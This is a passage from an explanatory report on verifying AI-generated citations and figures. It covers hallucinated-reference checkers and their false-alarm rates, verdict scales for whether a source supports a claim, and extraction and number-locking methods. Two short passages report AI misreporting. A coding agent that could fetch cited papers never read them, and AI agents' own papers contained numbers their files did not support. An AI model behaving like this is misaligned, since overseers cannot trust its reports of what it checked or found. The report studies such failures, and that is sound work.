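An entry in a database does not prove that a work exists either. The assistants found an entry for a 2018 article on hardware security that appeared in Google Scholar only because other papers had cited it. The volume and page numbers did not match what the journal had published that year, and the journal's archive contained no such article. If a reference names a journal issue or a conference, the table of contents is better evidence than any search engine. The *GhostCite* researchers settled another case by checking the complete proceedings of a 2021 conference.

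Once a checker has found the right work, copying the database record is safer than asking a model to correct the reference from memory. In the *BibTeX* study, a program fetched the record and the model used it to revise its first attempt. This raised the share of fully correct references from 50.9% to 78.3% and introduced errors into only 0.8% of what had been correct. When the model searched and revised in a single step, it introduced errors into 4.8%.

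### How well automatic checkers work

A checker can fail by passing an invented reference or by flagging a real one. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) measures both errors using 2,526 references. Some are real, and each of the others has one of fourteen kinds of fault, from a made-up DOI to an invented paper. Most of the faulty references are altered versions of real ones from machine learning conferences. A DOI lookup alone caught 22% of the faulty references in the main test set.

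Twelve language models classified the references as real or faulty without looking anything up. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 91.6% of the faulty ones and wrongly flagged 16.1% of the real ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged only 5.0% of the real ones but missed more than half of the faulty ones, while DeepSeek-V3.2 flagged 70.2% of the real ones. Swapped authors and slightly altered titles were the hardest errors for most models to detect, because detecting them requires exact knowledge of the record.

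Giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 database access raised the share of real references it flagged from 12.7% to 43.1% in tests run in May 2026. Kim and colleagues explain that the models tended to flag a reference after one failed lookup, although real papers are often missing from one database or another. They got better results by running a conventional program first and passing only the uncertain cases to a model. This combination caught 99.0% of faulty references and flagged 3.7% of real ones. However, they developed the program alongside the test and regard these figures as a best case.

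Models are especially likely to mistakenly flag real papers published after their training. GPT-5.1 flagged 41% of real references in the main set and 76% of those from 2024 and 2025. Someone using such a model to check a summary of recent research would still have to look up most of the summary's references. False-alarm rates are also unstable. Rewording the prompt changed a model's rate by 10 to 37 percentage points, and Claude Opus 4.7's rate rose from 7.2% in May to 15.4% in September.

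*CiteAudit* gives even more reason to distrust a single test result. Shi and colleagues built one test set by altering real references and collected another from actual manuscripts. GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of the 3,586 real references in the first set but 1,379 of the 2,889 (48%) in the second. Claude Sonnet 4.5's false-alarm rate fell from 94% to 26%. Shi and colleagues describe the two sets as strongly consistent, partly because the commercial checker GPTZero caught 72% of the faulty references in both, but GPTZero's false-alarm rate rose from 17% to 47%. A checker's performance on an artificial test set is evidently a poor guide to how many real references it will flag in a manuscript.

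Both tests also count some bibliographic errors as fakes. *CiteAudit* labels a reference fake if any important field is inconsistent with the record, and four of the fault types in *HALLMARK* are inaccurate descriptions of real works. When Kim and colleagues counted flags on those four types as false positives, their conventional program performed better alone than combined with a model. Someone who only wants to find nonexistent works may therefore need a different checker from someone who wants every detail to be right.

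*GhostCite* tested its thirteen models, with search turned on, on 100 references, half of them valid. On average, the models judged 38% correctly, which is worse than chance. A score this low suggests that the references were unusually deceptive. They came from the paper's audit of published work, and if the valid ones included some that CiteVerifier had flagged, those would have been among the hardest real references to recognise.

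### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose that 30 of 10,000 references are invented. That is 0.3%, about the rate that Liu and colleagues found for chatbots with web search. Suppose also that a tool flags 95% of invented references and 1% of real ones. On average, it will flag 28.5 of the 30 invented references and 99.7 of the 9,970 real ones. Of those roughly 128 flagged references, about 22% will be invented.

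The tool's accuracy sounds excellent, but there are more than 300 real references for every invented one, so even a small error rate on the real ones produces most of the flags. In general, if p is the share of references that are invented, d the share of those that the tool catches and f the share of real ones that it flags, the share of flags that are right is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

The checkers in the published tests do worse than the hypothetical one. The table shows what their measured rates would give for the same 10,000 references, counting every kind of fault in the tests as an invented reference.

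| Checker | Caught, of 30 invented | Wrongly flagged, of 9,970 real | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary tool | 28 or 29 | 100 | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro without lookups (Kim and colleagues) | 14 | 499 | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 without lookups (Kim and colleagues) | 27 | 1,605 | 2% |
| Conventional program, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Kim and colleagues) | 30 | 369 | 7% |
| The checker built for *CiteAudit* (Shi and colleagues) | 29 | 514 | 5% |

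Shi and colleagues report that 75% of their checker's flags were right on references from real manuscripts. The table gives 5% for the same checker because only 0.3% of the references here are faulty, compared with 14% in their test set. A published precision figure means little without the share of faulty references in the test. Kim and colleagues assume a share of 2% for conference submissions, at which 16% of Gemini's flags would be right.

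By the same arithmetic, flags are far more reliable on a list that a model has written from memory. If 35% of the references are invented, as Topaz and colleagues found for models released in 2026, 98% of the imaginary tool's flags would be right. A checker can reasonably treat a flagged reference on such a list as invented until it is found, whereas a flagged reference in a manuscript by careful authors is probably real.

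False alarms can be much rarer than in the table. CiteVerifier examined about 2.2 million references and flagged 2,530, of which 739 proved to be wrong or untraceable, so it wrongly flagged fewer than one reference in a thousand. A false-alarm rate of 1% would have produced about 22,000 false alarms, which would have taken the same sixteen assistants nearly nine months to check. CiteVerifier raises fewer false alarms because it flags a reference only after every search has failed, whereas the models that Kim and colleagues tested often stopped at the first failure.

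It is less clear how many invented references CiteVerifier missed. The researchers checked 400 of the references it had passed and found no faults. But faulty references were so rare that a sample of 400 would probably have contained none even if the program had missed as many as it caught. Finding none in 400 is compatible with up to about 0.75% of the passed references being faulty, or some 16,000.

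Searching more databases for flagged references can remove many false alarms before anyone has to read them. If this cleared nine-tenths of the real references that the imaginary tool had flagged, and none of the invented ones, about 38 flags would remain and 74% of them would be correct. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only when it is missing from several databases or its details contradict a record, and having a person check any reference that is missing from only one. They also point out that flagging a reference amounts to accusing a named author, so a tool should report that it found no match and list the databases it searched.

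## Checking that the source supports the claim

After finding the cited work, a checker has to decide whether it supports the sentence that cites it. The result depends on how much of the work the checker reads and how far the checker lets the sentence differ from it.

### The steps for one pair

People and programs follow much the same procedure for a single claim-source pair.

1. Rewrite the claim so that it makes sense on its own. Replace "this effect" or "they" with whatever the words refer to, and cut anything the citing author has added to the source's finding, such as a practical implication.
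2. Split compound claims into separate pairs. The source for "the drug lowers blood pressure and is safe in pregnancy" may support only one half.
3. Get the full text and confirm that it is the right document. Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz (2026), in *Ref Verifier*, describe a checking program for peer reviewers. Only 93% of the PDFs it downloaded matched the cited work.
4. Find every passage that bears on the claim, including any that count against it. The source may use quite different words from the claim.
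5. Reach a verdict from the source alone. A checker who already believes the claim can easily accept a passage that falls short of it.
6. Record the verdict together with the passage, word for word, and its location. Anyone who doubts the verdict can then review it without reading the whole work.

### Five verdicts and the boundaries between them

| Verdict | When it applies | Rule for the boundary |
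|---|---|---|
| Supported | The source asserts everything in the claim. | If the claim is broader, stronger or more exact than the source, it is only partly supported. |
| Partly supported | The source asserts the core of the claim but not all of it. | If a qualification would repair the claim, it is partly supported. If the repair means replacing what the claim asserts, it is contradicted. |
| Contradicted | The source asserts something incompatible with the claim. | The source has to take a position. Silence is not contradiction. |
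| Unrelated | The source neither asserts nor denies the claim, even if it is on the same topic. | The checker must have read the whole source. Otherwise the claim cannot be checked. |
| Cannot be checked | The checker could not get the source, or could not get enough of it to decide. | This describes the check and is not a fault in the citation. |

Partly supported claims usually count as minor quotation errors, while contradicted and unrelated claims count as major ones. In *Understanding before verifying*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a similar scale with six labels and assign the most serious one that fits. Their three annotators revised the guidelines over several practice rounds and reached an agreement score (kappa) of about 0.75, compared with 0.31 for Sarol's biomedical collection. The texts and raters differed, but clear rules for choosing between labels probably explain some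 of the gap.

"Partly supported" is the hardest category to separate from its neighbours. Haan applies it to a claim that exercise "guarantees" a 50% reduction in cardiovascular risk, where the source reports reductions of up to 50% in some studies. Haan labels another claim, that vitamin D prevents all cases of osteoporosis, as uncertain, where the source describes varying effectiveness. Both claims overstate a real finding and could be fixed with a qualification, so under the rules above both are partly supported.

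How a test counts partial support can affect its result more than any other factor. Mocan and colleagues ran their program on Sarol's collection, which has no "partially supported" category. Counting the program's "partially supported" verdicts as "supported" gave an accuracy of 72%, while counting the same verdicts as "not enough information" gave 32%.

Programs also tend to confuse sources that don't mention a claim with sources they couldn't read. The instructions in *Peerify* (2026), a test of claims that peer reviewers make about papers, put both under "not determined". But if a source never mentions the claim, that is a reason to remove the citation, while a source behind a paywall still needs to be obtained and checked. Similarly, an automatic verifier that Naboulsi used matched human labels on only 46% of a hand-checked sample, partly because it confused works it couldn't find with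 works that don't exist.

### One claim from start to finish

In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a long report to test judge models. One altered sentence, which cites an online OpenStax textbook, describes the Taylor series as "a finite sum of terms" for approximating functions near a point.

The sentence already makes sense on its own, but it contains two claims, that a Taylor series is a finite sum and that it is used to approximate functions near a point. The checker next opens the source. The web address leads to the first volume of the OpenStax calculus textbook, but Taylor series are covered in the second. The checker can note this bibliographic error and continue with the second volume.

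The relevant passage is the definition, which gives the Taylor series of a function f at a point a as

f(a) + f′(a)(x − a) + f″(a)(x − a)²/2! + …

with the sum running to infinity. The first claim is therefore contradicted. No qualification would rescue it, because "finite" has to become "infinite". The second is supported, since the same chapter uses the first few terms of the series to approximate functions. If the sentence needs a single verdict, the more serious one applies, and the pair is contradicted. The record should contain the definition, its section number and the note about the volume.

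Leung and colleagues ask their judges two questions about each pair: whether the source is on topic and whether it supports the claim. They pass this pair on topic but fail it on support. Separating the questions helps because judges often confuse them. Most disagreements about relevance in the test arose when a source was on topic but did not match the claim's facts.

### What counts as support

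The usual standard for support is Attributable to Identified Sources, which Rashkin and colleagues set out in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2023). A statement s is attributable to a set of passages P if an ordinary listener would agree with the sentence "According to P, s".

Raters applying the standard first discard any statement they cannot understand without further context. They then decide whether the passages support everything in each remaining statement. A statement with one unsupported detail fails, so the standard has no equivalent of "partly supported". The standard also ties each statement to the time it was made, since "the latest trial" may refer to a different trial a year later. Like citation fidelity, it does not require the claim to be true.

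Programs often use an entailment test to check whether a passage supports a claim. The claim passes if it must be true, or very probably is, when the passage is true. "All forty patients recovered" entails "most of the patients recovered", but it does not entail "the drug cured the patients", because they might have recovered without it. The usual labels are entailment, contradiction and neutral, with neutral used for any claim that the passage neither entails nor contradicts.

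Small language models trained specifically for this test, mostly on pairs of short sentences, do badly on scientific papers. In *Peerify*, none of these models scored above 0.24 in macro F1, while the best general-purpose language models scored 0.45 to 0.50 where the paper itself could settle the claim. For each verdict, F1 combines how many of the true cases the model finds with how many of its answers are right. Macro F1 averages these scores over all the verdicts, so a rare verdict counts as much as a common one.

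One of the small models, BART-MNLI, had an accuracy of 51% and a macro F1 of 0.226. On a test with three possible verdicts, a program that gave every claim the same verdict could get the same scores, so the model may have been giving nearly every claim the same verdict.

General-purpose models do much better as judges when the question is narrow. In *FACTUM* (2026), two people labelled 100 judgments about whether a source supported a statement, and the kappa between them was 0.71. The judge model's kappa with the human labels was 0.68, so it agreed with people almost as well as they agreed with each other.

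Leung and colleagues compared eight judge models on 624 pairs and found kappas of 0.58 to 0.70 for judging whether the source supported the claim. The differences were too small to show which model was best. GPT-5-mini scored 0.65 at roughly a twentieth of the cost of Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.70. Both scores may be inflated because these models were among the six that proposed the labels before a person reviewed them.

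In 115 of the pairs, the six labelling models disagreed about whether the source supported the claim. On those pairs, no model matched the human reviewer's final verdict more than 67% of the time. It is therefore a sensible use of a person's time to run two or three models as judges and read only the pairs they disagree on, although this will miss any errors the judges share.

### Why citing sentences mislead automatic checkers

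The simplest automatic check searches the cited paper using the unedited citing sentence, then compares that sentence with the passages it finds. He et al. identify three ways this goes wrong.

The first problem is scope, or how much of a sentence the citation is meant to support. Consider an invented example: "Social networks have changed how firms recruit, since most users list their employer [12]." Source 12 may be a survey of user profiles that never mentions recruitment and is cited only for the second clause. If a checker searches the source using the whole sentence, the search will target passages on recruitment, and a judge may then reject the citation because the source has none.

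Models can also misjudge a claim because the citing sentence and the source refer to the same work differently. A citing sentence may begin "Boyd and Ellison (2007) report that", while the paper uses "this study" or "we". He et al. noticed that models sometimes failed to connect the names with the paper they were given, even when the prompt explained the connection, and marked faithful claims as errors.

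Finally, a sentence may combine several findings. The search then returns plenty of evidence for one and none for another, so the verdict reflects only part of the claim.

Their remedy, claim normalization, has a language model rewrite the sentence before the search. The model keeps only the part that the reference is meant to support, makes "The study" the subject, and joins multiple findings with "and". The invented sentence becomes "The study found that most users list their employer." Unlike the procedure above, this keeps compound claims in one sentence, but the parts are just as visible. The search model then selects up to ten sentences from the full text, and software matches each one to the original wording, because models sometimes paraphrase what they are supposed to copy.

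He and colleagues tested this on 1,444 citations from library and information science, holding back 144 for the final test. They used nine small models trained for the task and nine general-purpose models to give the verdicts. All eighteen did better with normalization. Average macro F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.56 for the small models and from 0.47 to 0.56 for the general-purpose ones. The abstract describes the first gain as 12%, but it is 12 percentage points, or about 27% of the starting score.

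That comparison slightly favours normalization, because each model's best result with it was chosen from more configurations than the older method had. The ablation, in which the researchers varied the claim and the evidence separately, avoids this problem. The table gives average scores for the small models.

| What varied | Version | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Sentences that people selected | 0.550 |
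| | Sentences a language model found using the rewritten claim | 0.551 |
| | Sentences a language model found using the original sentence | 0.439 |
| | Sentences a keyword search found using the original sentence | 0.425 |
| | The abstract alone | 0.444 |
| Claim given to the judge | Rewritten by a person | 0.503 |
| | Rewritten by a language model | 0.468 |
| | Original sentence | 0.449 |

Rewriting the claim helps mainly by improving the search. The choice of evidence explained nearly four times as much of the variation in scores as the wording of the claim did, and about eleven times as much for the general-purpose models. When the original sentence was the query, searching the full text was no better than reading the abstract. Searching with the rewritten claim raised the share of relevant sentences that the language model found from 50% to 64%, and the verdicts improved only then.

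Even when people prepared the claims and evidence, the eighteen models averaged less than 0.6, and the best, GPT-5-mini, reached 0.75. Much of the difficulty evidently lies in reaching the verdict. The study covers only one field and used GPT-5-mini for all the rewriting and searching. The full procedure costs a little over one cent per citation, mostly for reading the cited paper.

### How well complete tools perform

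SemanticCite, Haan's program, cuts the source into chunks of up to 512 characters. It retrieves fifteen chunks that are close in meaning to the claim and fifteen that share keywords with it, and a ranking model keeps the top three. A language model then labels the claim supported, partially supported, unsupported or uncertain, and explains the label.

The best versions were right on 66% of 112 test citations. Haan also reports a weighted accuracy of 84%, which gives partial credit for near misses. This credit is generous, since calling an unsupported claim "supported" still earns a third of a point. GPT-4.1 supplied the correct answers, so both figures measure agreement with another model rather than with a person.

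Ref Verifier works on whole manuscripts. It extracts the sentences that contain citations, checks the references against databases, downloads the freely available papers, and uses a language model to find evidence and judge whether it supports each claim. On 145 claim-source pairs from eight manuscripts, its verdicts matched a human annotator's 71% of the time.

For comparison with that figure, a program that answered "supported" every time would have scored 81%, because the annotator marked 118 of the pairs as supported, but it would have caught no errors. Ref Verifier answered "partially supported" for 25 of those 118 pairs, which accounts for most of the disagreements. Such over-caution wastes a reviewer's time but does little other harm. Missing a bad citation matters more, but how often the program does so can't be determined from eight mostly sound manuscripts and a single annotator.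 Eleven reviewers who tried the program rated it as useful, but most of them strongly agreed that they would recheck a "not supported" verdict themselves.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted errors in papers to measure directly how many were missed. They altered citing sentences in fifteen astrophysics and fifteen machine learning papers, making 45 citation errors in each field. One edit changed a property "observed" in giant molecular clouds to one "predicted by hydrodynamic simulations", although the cited work was purely observational.

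The reviewing system Skepthical has a citation module that selects a paper's most important cited statements, one per 10,000 characters, up to ten. It downloads the cited papers from a preprint server and has a model judge each statement using only the paper it cites. A second pass looks for up to three more statements that seem suspicious.

Skepthical caught 46.7% of the planted citation errors in astrophysics, while none of the other eleven systems caught more than 26.7%. But its citation module identified only 11 of the 21 errors Skepthical caught, or about a quarter of all those planted. The other ten turned up elsewhere in Skepthical's reviews, which also draw on several models reading the paper as a whole. The module missed errors mainly because it never selected the altered statements for checking, a problem that better judgment wouldn't fix. Checking every cited statement against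 its source would fix it, and at the cost He and colleagues report, this would take little more than a dollar for a paper with a hundred citations.

In machine learning, Skepthical caught 53.3% of the 45 errors, while three systems that did not have to open the cited papers caught 58% to 60%. This is partly because more of the machine learning errors could be recognised from general knowledge, such as a famous method credited to the wrong paper. Zubeldia and colleagues put 14 of the 45 in that category, compared with 4 in astrophysics. The models also seem to have learned the machine learning literature better. A judge's success on well-known work is therefore weak evidence that it reads the cited papers.

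A model with access to papers may not read them. The coding agent Claude Code could download papers during the astrophysics test, but its records show that it never did.

### Hard cases

**Only the abstract is available.** An abstract can settle a claim that it directly states or contradicts. If it doesn't mention the claim, the paper may still support it, because most of a paper's details are outside the abstract. SemanticCite uses the abstract when it has no full text, but in the ablation above the score was 0.444 with only the abstract and 0.551 with the full text. Ref Verifier obtained the full text of 86% of references in computer science but only 35% in biomedicine. Its users also found cases where the program answered "not supported" after a paywall had limited it to a paper's first pages. The right verdict in those cases is "cannot be checked", with a note of which pages were available.

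**The support is spread over several passages.** A claim that a drug worked better in older women may rest on a definition in the methods, a row in a table and a caveat in the discussion. Annotators for He and colleagues marked an average of 7.27 sentences of evidence per claim, though some of these repeated each other. A program that passes three short excerpts to its judge will sometimes leave out necessary evidence, and the judge will then rate a sound citation as partly supported.

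When a sentence cites several sources together, SemanticCite evaluates each one separately, so it can return "partially supported" for each of three papers that jointly establish the claim. A checker should keep these individual ratings but also assess whether the sources together support the whole sentence.

**The source reports a result that its authors reject.** Suppose a paper finds that coffee drinkers have more heart attacks, then shows that the difference disappears after accounting for smoking, and someone cites it for the claim that coffee causes heart attacks. A judge that sees only the first result may well pass the claim, but a reader of the whole paper would call it contradicted. Papers also describe earlier findings in order to dispute them, and a sentence from such a description can match a claim perfectly. "According to P" is a safe test only if P includes the authors' own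 conclusion. The checker should therefore read on from any matching passage to the discussion, and record both passages if they conflict.

If a cited paper has been retracted, the checker should record that in a separate field from the verdict on support, because retraction does not change what the paper contains. In 2010 *The Lancet* retracted the 1998 paper by Andrew Wakefield and colleagues that suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. A sentence stating that the paper described twelve children is still supported. A sentence stating that it proved the link was contradicted even before the retraction, because the paper stated that it had not proved one. But no summary should use the paper as evidence without mentioning the retraction. A PDF saved before 2010 does not include the retraction notice, so the checker has to look at the publisher's current page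 or search a database of retractions.

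## Checking numbers, units and qualifications

A summary can copy a figure exactly from the right paper and still misreport it by leaving out the group it describes, the comparison or the time period. Papers often give these details away from the figure itself, such as in a table heading or the methods section.

In an invented randomised trial, 12 of 80 treated patients and 24 of 80 untreated patients relapsed within twelve months. The risk of relapse was 15% with treatment and 30% without it. Treatment therefore halved the risk (the relative change), or lowered it by 15 percentage points (the absolute change). Calling this "a 15% reduction" is wrong, because cutting a 30% risk by 15% leaves 25.5%.

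A treatment that cuts a risk from two in a million to one in a million halves it, but the absolute reduction is only one in a million. A summary should therefore give the risks with and without treatment, or both the relative and absolute reductions.

### How a figure changes its meaning

Each faulty summary below uses a number that someone could correctly derive from the trial.

| Faulty summary | What changed |
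|---|---|
| Treatment cut the risk of relapse by 15%. | Percentage points became per cent. |
| Treatment cut the risk by 50 percentage points. | A relative change became an absolute one. The risk was only 30% to begin with. |
| A third of treated patients relapsed. | The denominator changed. Treated patients made up a third of the 36 who relapsed. |
| With treatment, 30% of patients relapsed. | The figure belongs to the other group. |
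| Only 15% of treated patients ever relapse. | The trial lasted twelve months. |
| Treatment lowers the risk by 73%. | A bound became the estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the relative reduction runs from about 7% to 73%. |
| Treatment halves the risk of relapse. | The uncertainty is missing, and a result from 160 patients has become a general rule. |

If doctors had chosen which patients to treat, the same counts would show only an association, because the doctors might have treated the healthier patients. A summary could also get every detail right but credit the result to the wrong trial. *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis* (2026) therefore counts an extracted value as correct only if the model attributes it to the right paper.

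Medical papers often report odds instead of risks. The odds of relapse are the number of patients who relapsed divided by the number who did not, or 12/68 with treatment and 24/56 without. The ratio of the two is 0.41, so the odds fell by 59% while the risk fell by 50%. A summary that reports this odds ratio as "59% less likely to relapse" exaggerates the benefit, and the exaggeration grows as the outcome becomes more common.

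### Checking a figure field by field

A checker can fill in one record from the source and another from the summary, then compare them.

| Field | Source record for the invented trial | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 12 and 24 | Digits, sign, decimal point and rounding |
| Unit | Patients who relapsed | Per cent or percentage points; thousands or millions; currency |
| Population | 80 treated and 80 untreated patients | Who is in the denominator |
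| Comparison | Treated against untreated | Direction, baseline, and relative or absolute change |
| Date | Within twelve months | Length of follow-up; year of the data, which may differ from the year of publication |
| Uncertainty | Not given; calculated 95% interval for the difference is 2 to 28 percentage points | Whether the summary gives the estimate or a bound |
| Location | Results section, page 6 | Study, version, page or table, and ideally the exact wording |

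If the summary leaves a field blank, the checker has to decide whether the missing detail would change a reader's conclusion.

The population field needs particular care because trials often report results both for everyone assigned to a treatment (intention-to-treat) and for only those who kept to it (per-protocol). *meta-pipe* (2026), which describes an automated system for reviewing trials, lists confusing the two as a known failure, along with taking data from the wrong table and picking the wrong main outcome.

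Figures can also differ between versions of a paper. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared people working with and without AI. The preprint, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, gives a precision of 98.9% for the AI-assisted group. The published abstract gives 99.2% for that group and 98.9% for the people working without AI. Someone who looked for the preprint's figure in the published abstract would therefore find it, but for the other group.

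Software should convert units before comparing values. *Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers* (2026) tested whether an automatic fact-checker could recognise equal quantities in different units, such as 1 g and 1,000 mg. The fact-checker was right 36.5% of the time, and training it on examples from a unit-converting program raised this to 98.2%.

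Notation can also cause false alarms. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (2026), the small model GPT-OSS-20B scored 1.7% on answers in scientific notation under strict scoring, but 98.8% once a program converted them to the expected format. Some errors were real, though. Of the 301 that remained in one set of tests, 265 were off by a factor of exactly 10, 100 or 1,000, which is easy to miss when the digits look right.

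### Summaries that claim more than the paper

Lost qualifications are harder to spot than wrong digits, because nothing in the summary looks false. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, gave ten models 200 abstracts and 100 medical articles and compared 4,900 summaries with the originals. They looked for summaries that turned a finding about the participants into a statement about a whole category, changed a result from past to present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation.

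One abstract reported that, among women who had had diabetes in pregnancy, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy lifestyle choice "significantly lowers the risk", which presents an association as a cause. Another abstract concluded that dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option", which omits the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and adds a claim about safety that was not in the original conclusion.

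The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts had a summary that added a broader claim of this kind.

| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 61 |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 8 |

Twenty of the abstracts already contained a broad claim, and LLaMA 3.3 broadened 71 of the remaining 80. Asking for accuracy made three of the four models broaden claims more often, and DeepSeek much more often. Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero cut the odds of a broad claim by 76% compared with a setting of 0.7.

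Peters and Chin-Yee also used *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors, to collect expert-written summaries of the 100 articles. These summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they made broad claims. The odds of a broad claim were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries of the same articles as in the experts' summaries.

The paper describes this as "nearly five times more likely", which treats odds as probabilities. It makes the same mistake in stating that LLaMA 3.3's summaries were 39 times more likely than the abstracts to contain a broad claim. For the medical abstracts, the actual proportions were 89% of summaries and 20% of abstracts, so such claims were about four and a half times as common in the summaries. A probability of 20% cannot increase 39-fold because the result would exceed 100%.

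The rates in the table probably overstate the harm. Peters and Chin-Yee counted a change from "was associated with" to "is associated with" as a broader claim, and did not assess whether the evidence justified it. All ten models date from early 2025 or before. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that models should report results in the past tense, which is easy to add to an instruction, but they did not test this.

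### How accurately models extract data

A systematic review gathers all the studies on a question and collects the same items from each, such as group sizes and numbers of events. This makes it a direct test of whether a model can find the right figures.

Gartlehner and colleagues ran their comparison inside six ongoing reviews, with 9,341 data items from 63 studies. In one group, Claude extracted the data and a person checked it. In the other, people did all the work. The error rate was 9.0% with Claude and 11.0% without it, and major errors affected 2.5% of items with Claude and 2.7% without it. The most common error in both groups was a missed item. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* reports a wider gap on 4,495 data points, with 93.1% accuracy for an AI system and 79.7% for human researchers.

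People also make simple copying mistakes. In slides on an earlier test, Gartlehner lists human errors that Claude exposed. One was a standard deviation recorded as 1.1 instead of 11.1. Another was a share of women recorded as 39.6% instead of 60.4%. The two percentages add up to 100, so someone probably copied the share of men.

Models seem to do worse on numbers than on text, but part of the difference comes from stricter grading of numbers. In *Automating the data extraction process for systematic reviews using GPT-4o and o3*, Kataoka, Takayama and colleagues (2025) required numbers to match exactly but accepted any text with the right meaning. In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026) tested three models from 2024 on 36 studies for a sepsis guideline. The models passed on 82% to 92% of background items,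 compared with 28% to 81% of outcome figures. A background item could pass with about a fifth of its information missing or wrong, while an outcome figure had to be entirely right.

Results for newer models also depend heavily on the task. Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, ran GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on 384 fields from eight orthopaedic studies. Both models were right on 82% of fields and both were wrong on 3.9%. A person who checked only the fields where the models disagreed would check about one in seven and miss errors in at most 3.9% of all fields. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Evidence Synthesis in Neuroimaging AI*, exact-match accuracy was only 46.5% for GPT-5.2 and 56.4% for a preview version of Gemini 3 Pro, but some items, such as the risk of data leakage, required judgement.

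Omissions were the main problem for the 2024 models, making up 73% to 93% of the outcome errors in Oami and colleagues' test, while invented values made up 4% to 10%. Better models omit less, so wrong values make up more of their remaining errors, and a wrong value is harder to notice than a missing one. *Toward Autonomous Extraction and Building of Machine-Readable Molecular Models from Publications* compares five models on 21 papers. GPT-4o missed 26% of the parameters and got 5% wrong, while Claude 4 Sonnet missed only 18 of 8,166 but still got 4% wrong.

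Wrong values were also the most common error in *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a test on health economics studies. They affected 13% of items overall and 25% of cost figures. Wrong values may be more common for costs because a cost has a currency, a price year and a time period as well as an amount.

A wrong value is often a real number that belongs to a different result or measure. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied papers that AI agents had written about their own experiments, and checked the numbers against the agents' files. Of 211 numbers that reported results, 53 lacked support, though 47 of those appeared in the files for a different run, group or statistic. One paper reported a standard deviation as an average error. Another gave 1.57 as a multiplier, when the matching entry was a timing of 1.57 seconds.

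A program that only checked whether each number appeared somewhere in the files would have passed 50 of the 53. Claude Opus 5.5, given the surrounding text and the three most likely matches, accepted 19 of them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues did better with a program that also compared the words around each number with the labels in the files. It approved 85 numbers, 78 of them sound, but failed to approve about half of the sound numbers. A person still needs to look at any number that fails such a check. The error rates may not apply to summaries of published papers, which contain far fewer numbers than an agent's files.

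### Letting software write the numbers

Some systems have the model write placeholders instead of figures, and software fills in the values from a table. For the invented trial, the model would write "{treated_relapsed} of {treated_total} treated patients relapsed", and the software would fill in 12 and 80. Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, tried this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on basketball statistics, and more than 99.5% of the placeholders pointed to the right field. Linking figures in the finished text to the table by matching their values gave the right field less than half the time.

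Placeholders prevent typing errors, but the model can still choose the wrong field. If it writes {untreated_relapsed} in a sentence about treated patients, the software will insert 24.

Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, proposes linking each number to a record of what it measures, for which place or group, when, and in what unit. Software then compares the number only with the value in the record and marks it as verified if the two match. For example, if a record gave the Philippines' economic growth in 2024 as 5.7%, the software would also verify the number in a sentence that linked to this record but gave 5.7% as Indonesia's growth.

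The rounding rule can also accept wrong numbers, because Solatorio's formula rounds both the source value and the displayed number before comparing them. At whole-number precision, it accepts 6% for a source value of 5.7%, as intended, but it would also accept 6.4%, which rounds to 6. A safer rule would round only the source value and require the displayed number to equal the result.

The system in *Provenance Before Prose* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) goes further by fixing the whole claim before the model writes anything. Software builds a list of claims from the statistical results, each with its source, numbers, direction and strongest permitted wording. The software prints the numbers and directions, and the model writes only the connecting text. In one example, 10,041 brain connections differed between obese and normal-weight people, but only 8 still did after adjustment for body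 mass index. The system puts both numbers in a single claim, so the report cannot give the first without the second.

A test of locked claims used 30 trial results, with 120 reports for each method. Among reports that stated a clear direction, the six other methods reversed the result 5.6% to 14.3% of the time, while locked claims never did. The highest rate came from a template in which software printed the numbers but the model chose which ones to use. Automatic scoring can miss such reversals. FActScore, a common measure of whether a text's facts have support, gave a perfect score to a report that described a decrease as an increase, because the report reused numbers from the source.

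All the methods started with the correct direction, so the test shows that locking preserves a direction but doesn't show that the system can work it out from a paper. Fan and colleagues also left out trials that found no significant difference, a result that a summary can easily overstate.

Code should also calculate any derived figures. In *AutoForest* (2026), a model extracts the number of events and patients in each group for measures such as the risk ratio, and a person can correct these inputs. For the invented trial, the calculation is

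risk ratio = (12/80) / (24/80) = 0.5

risk difference = 12/80 − 24/80 = −0.15, or 15 percentage points lower

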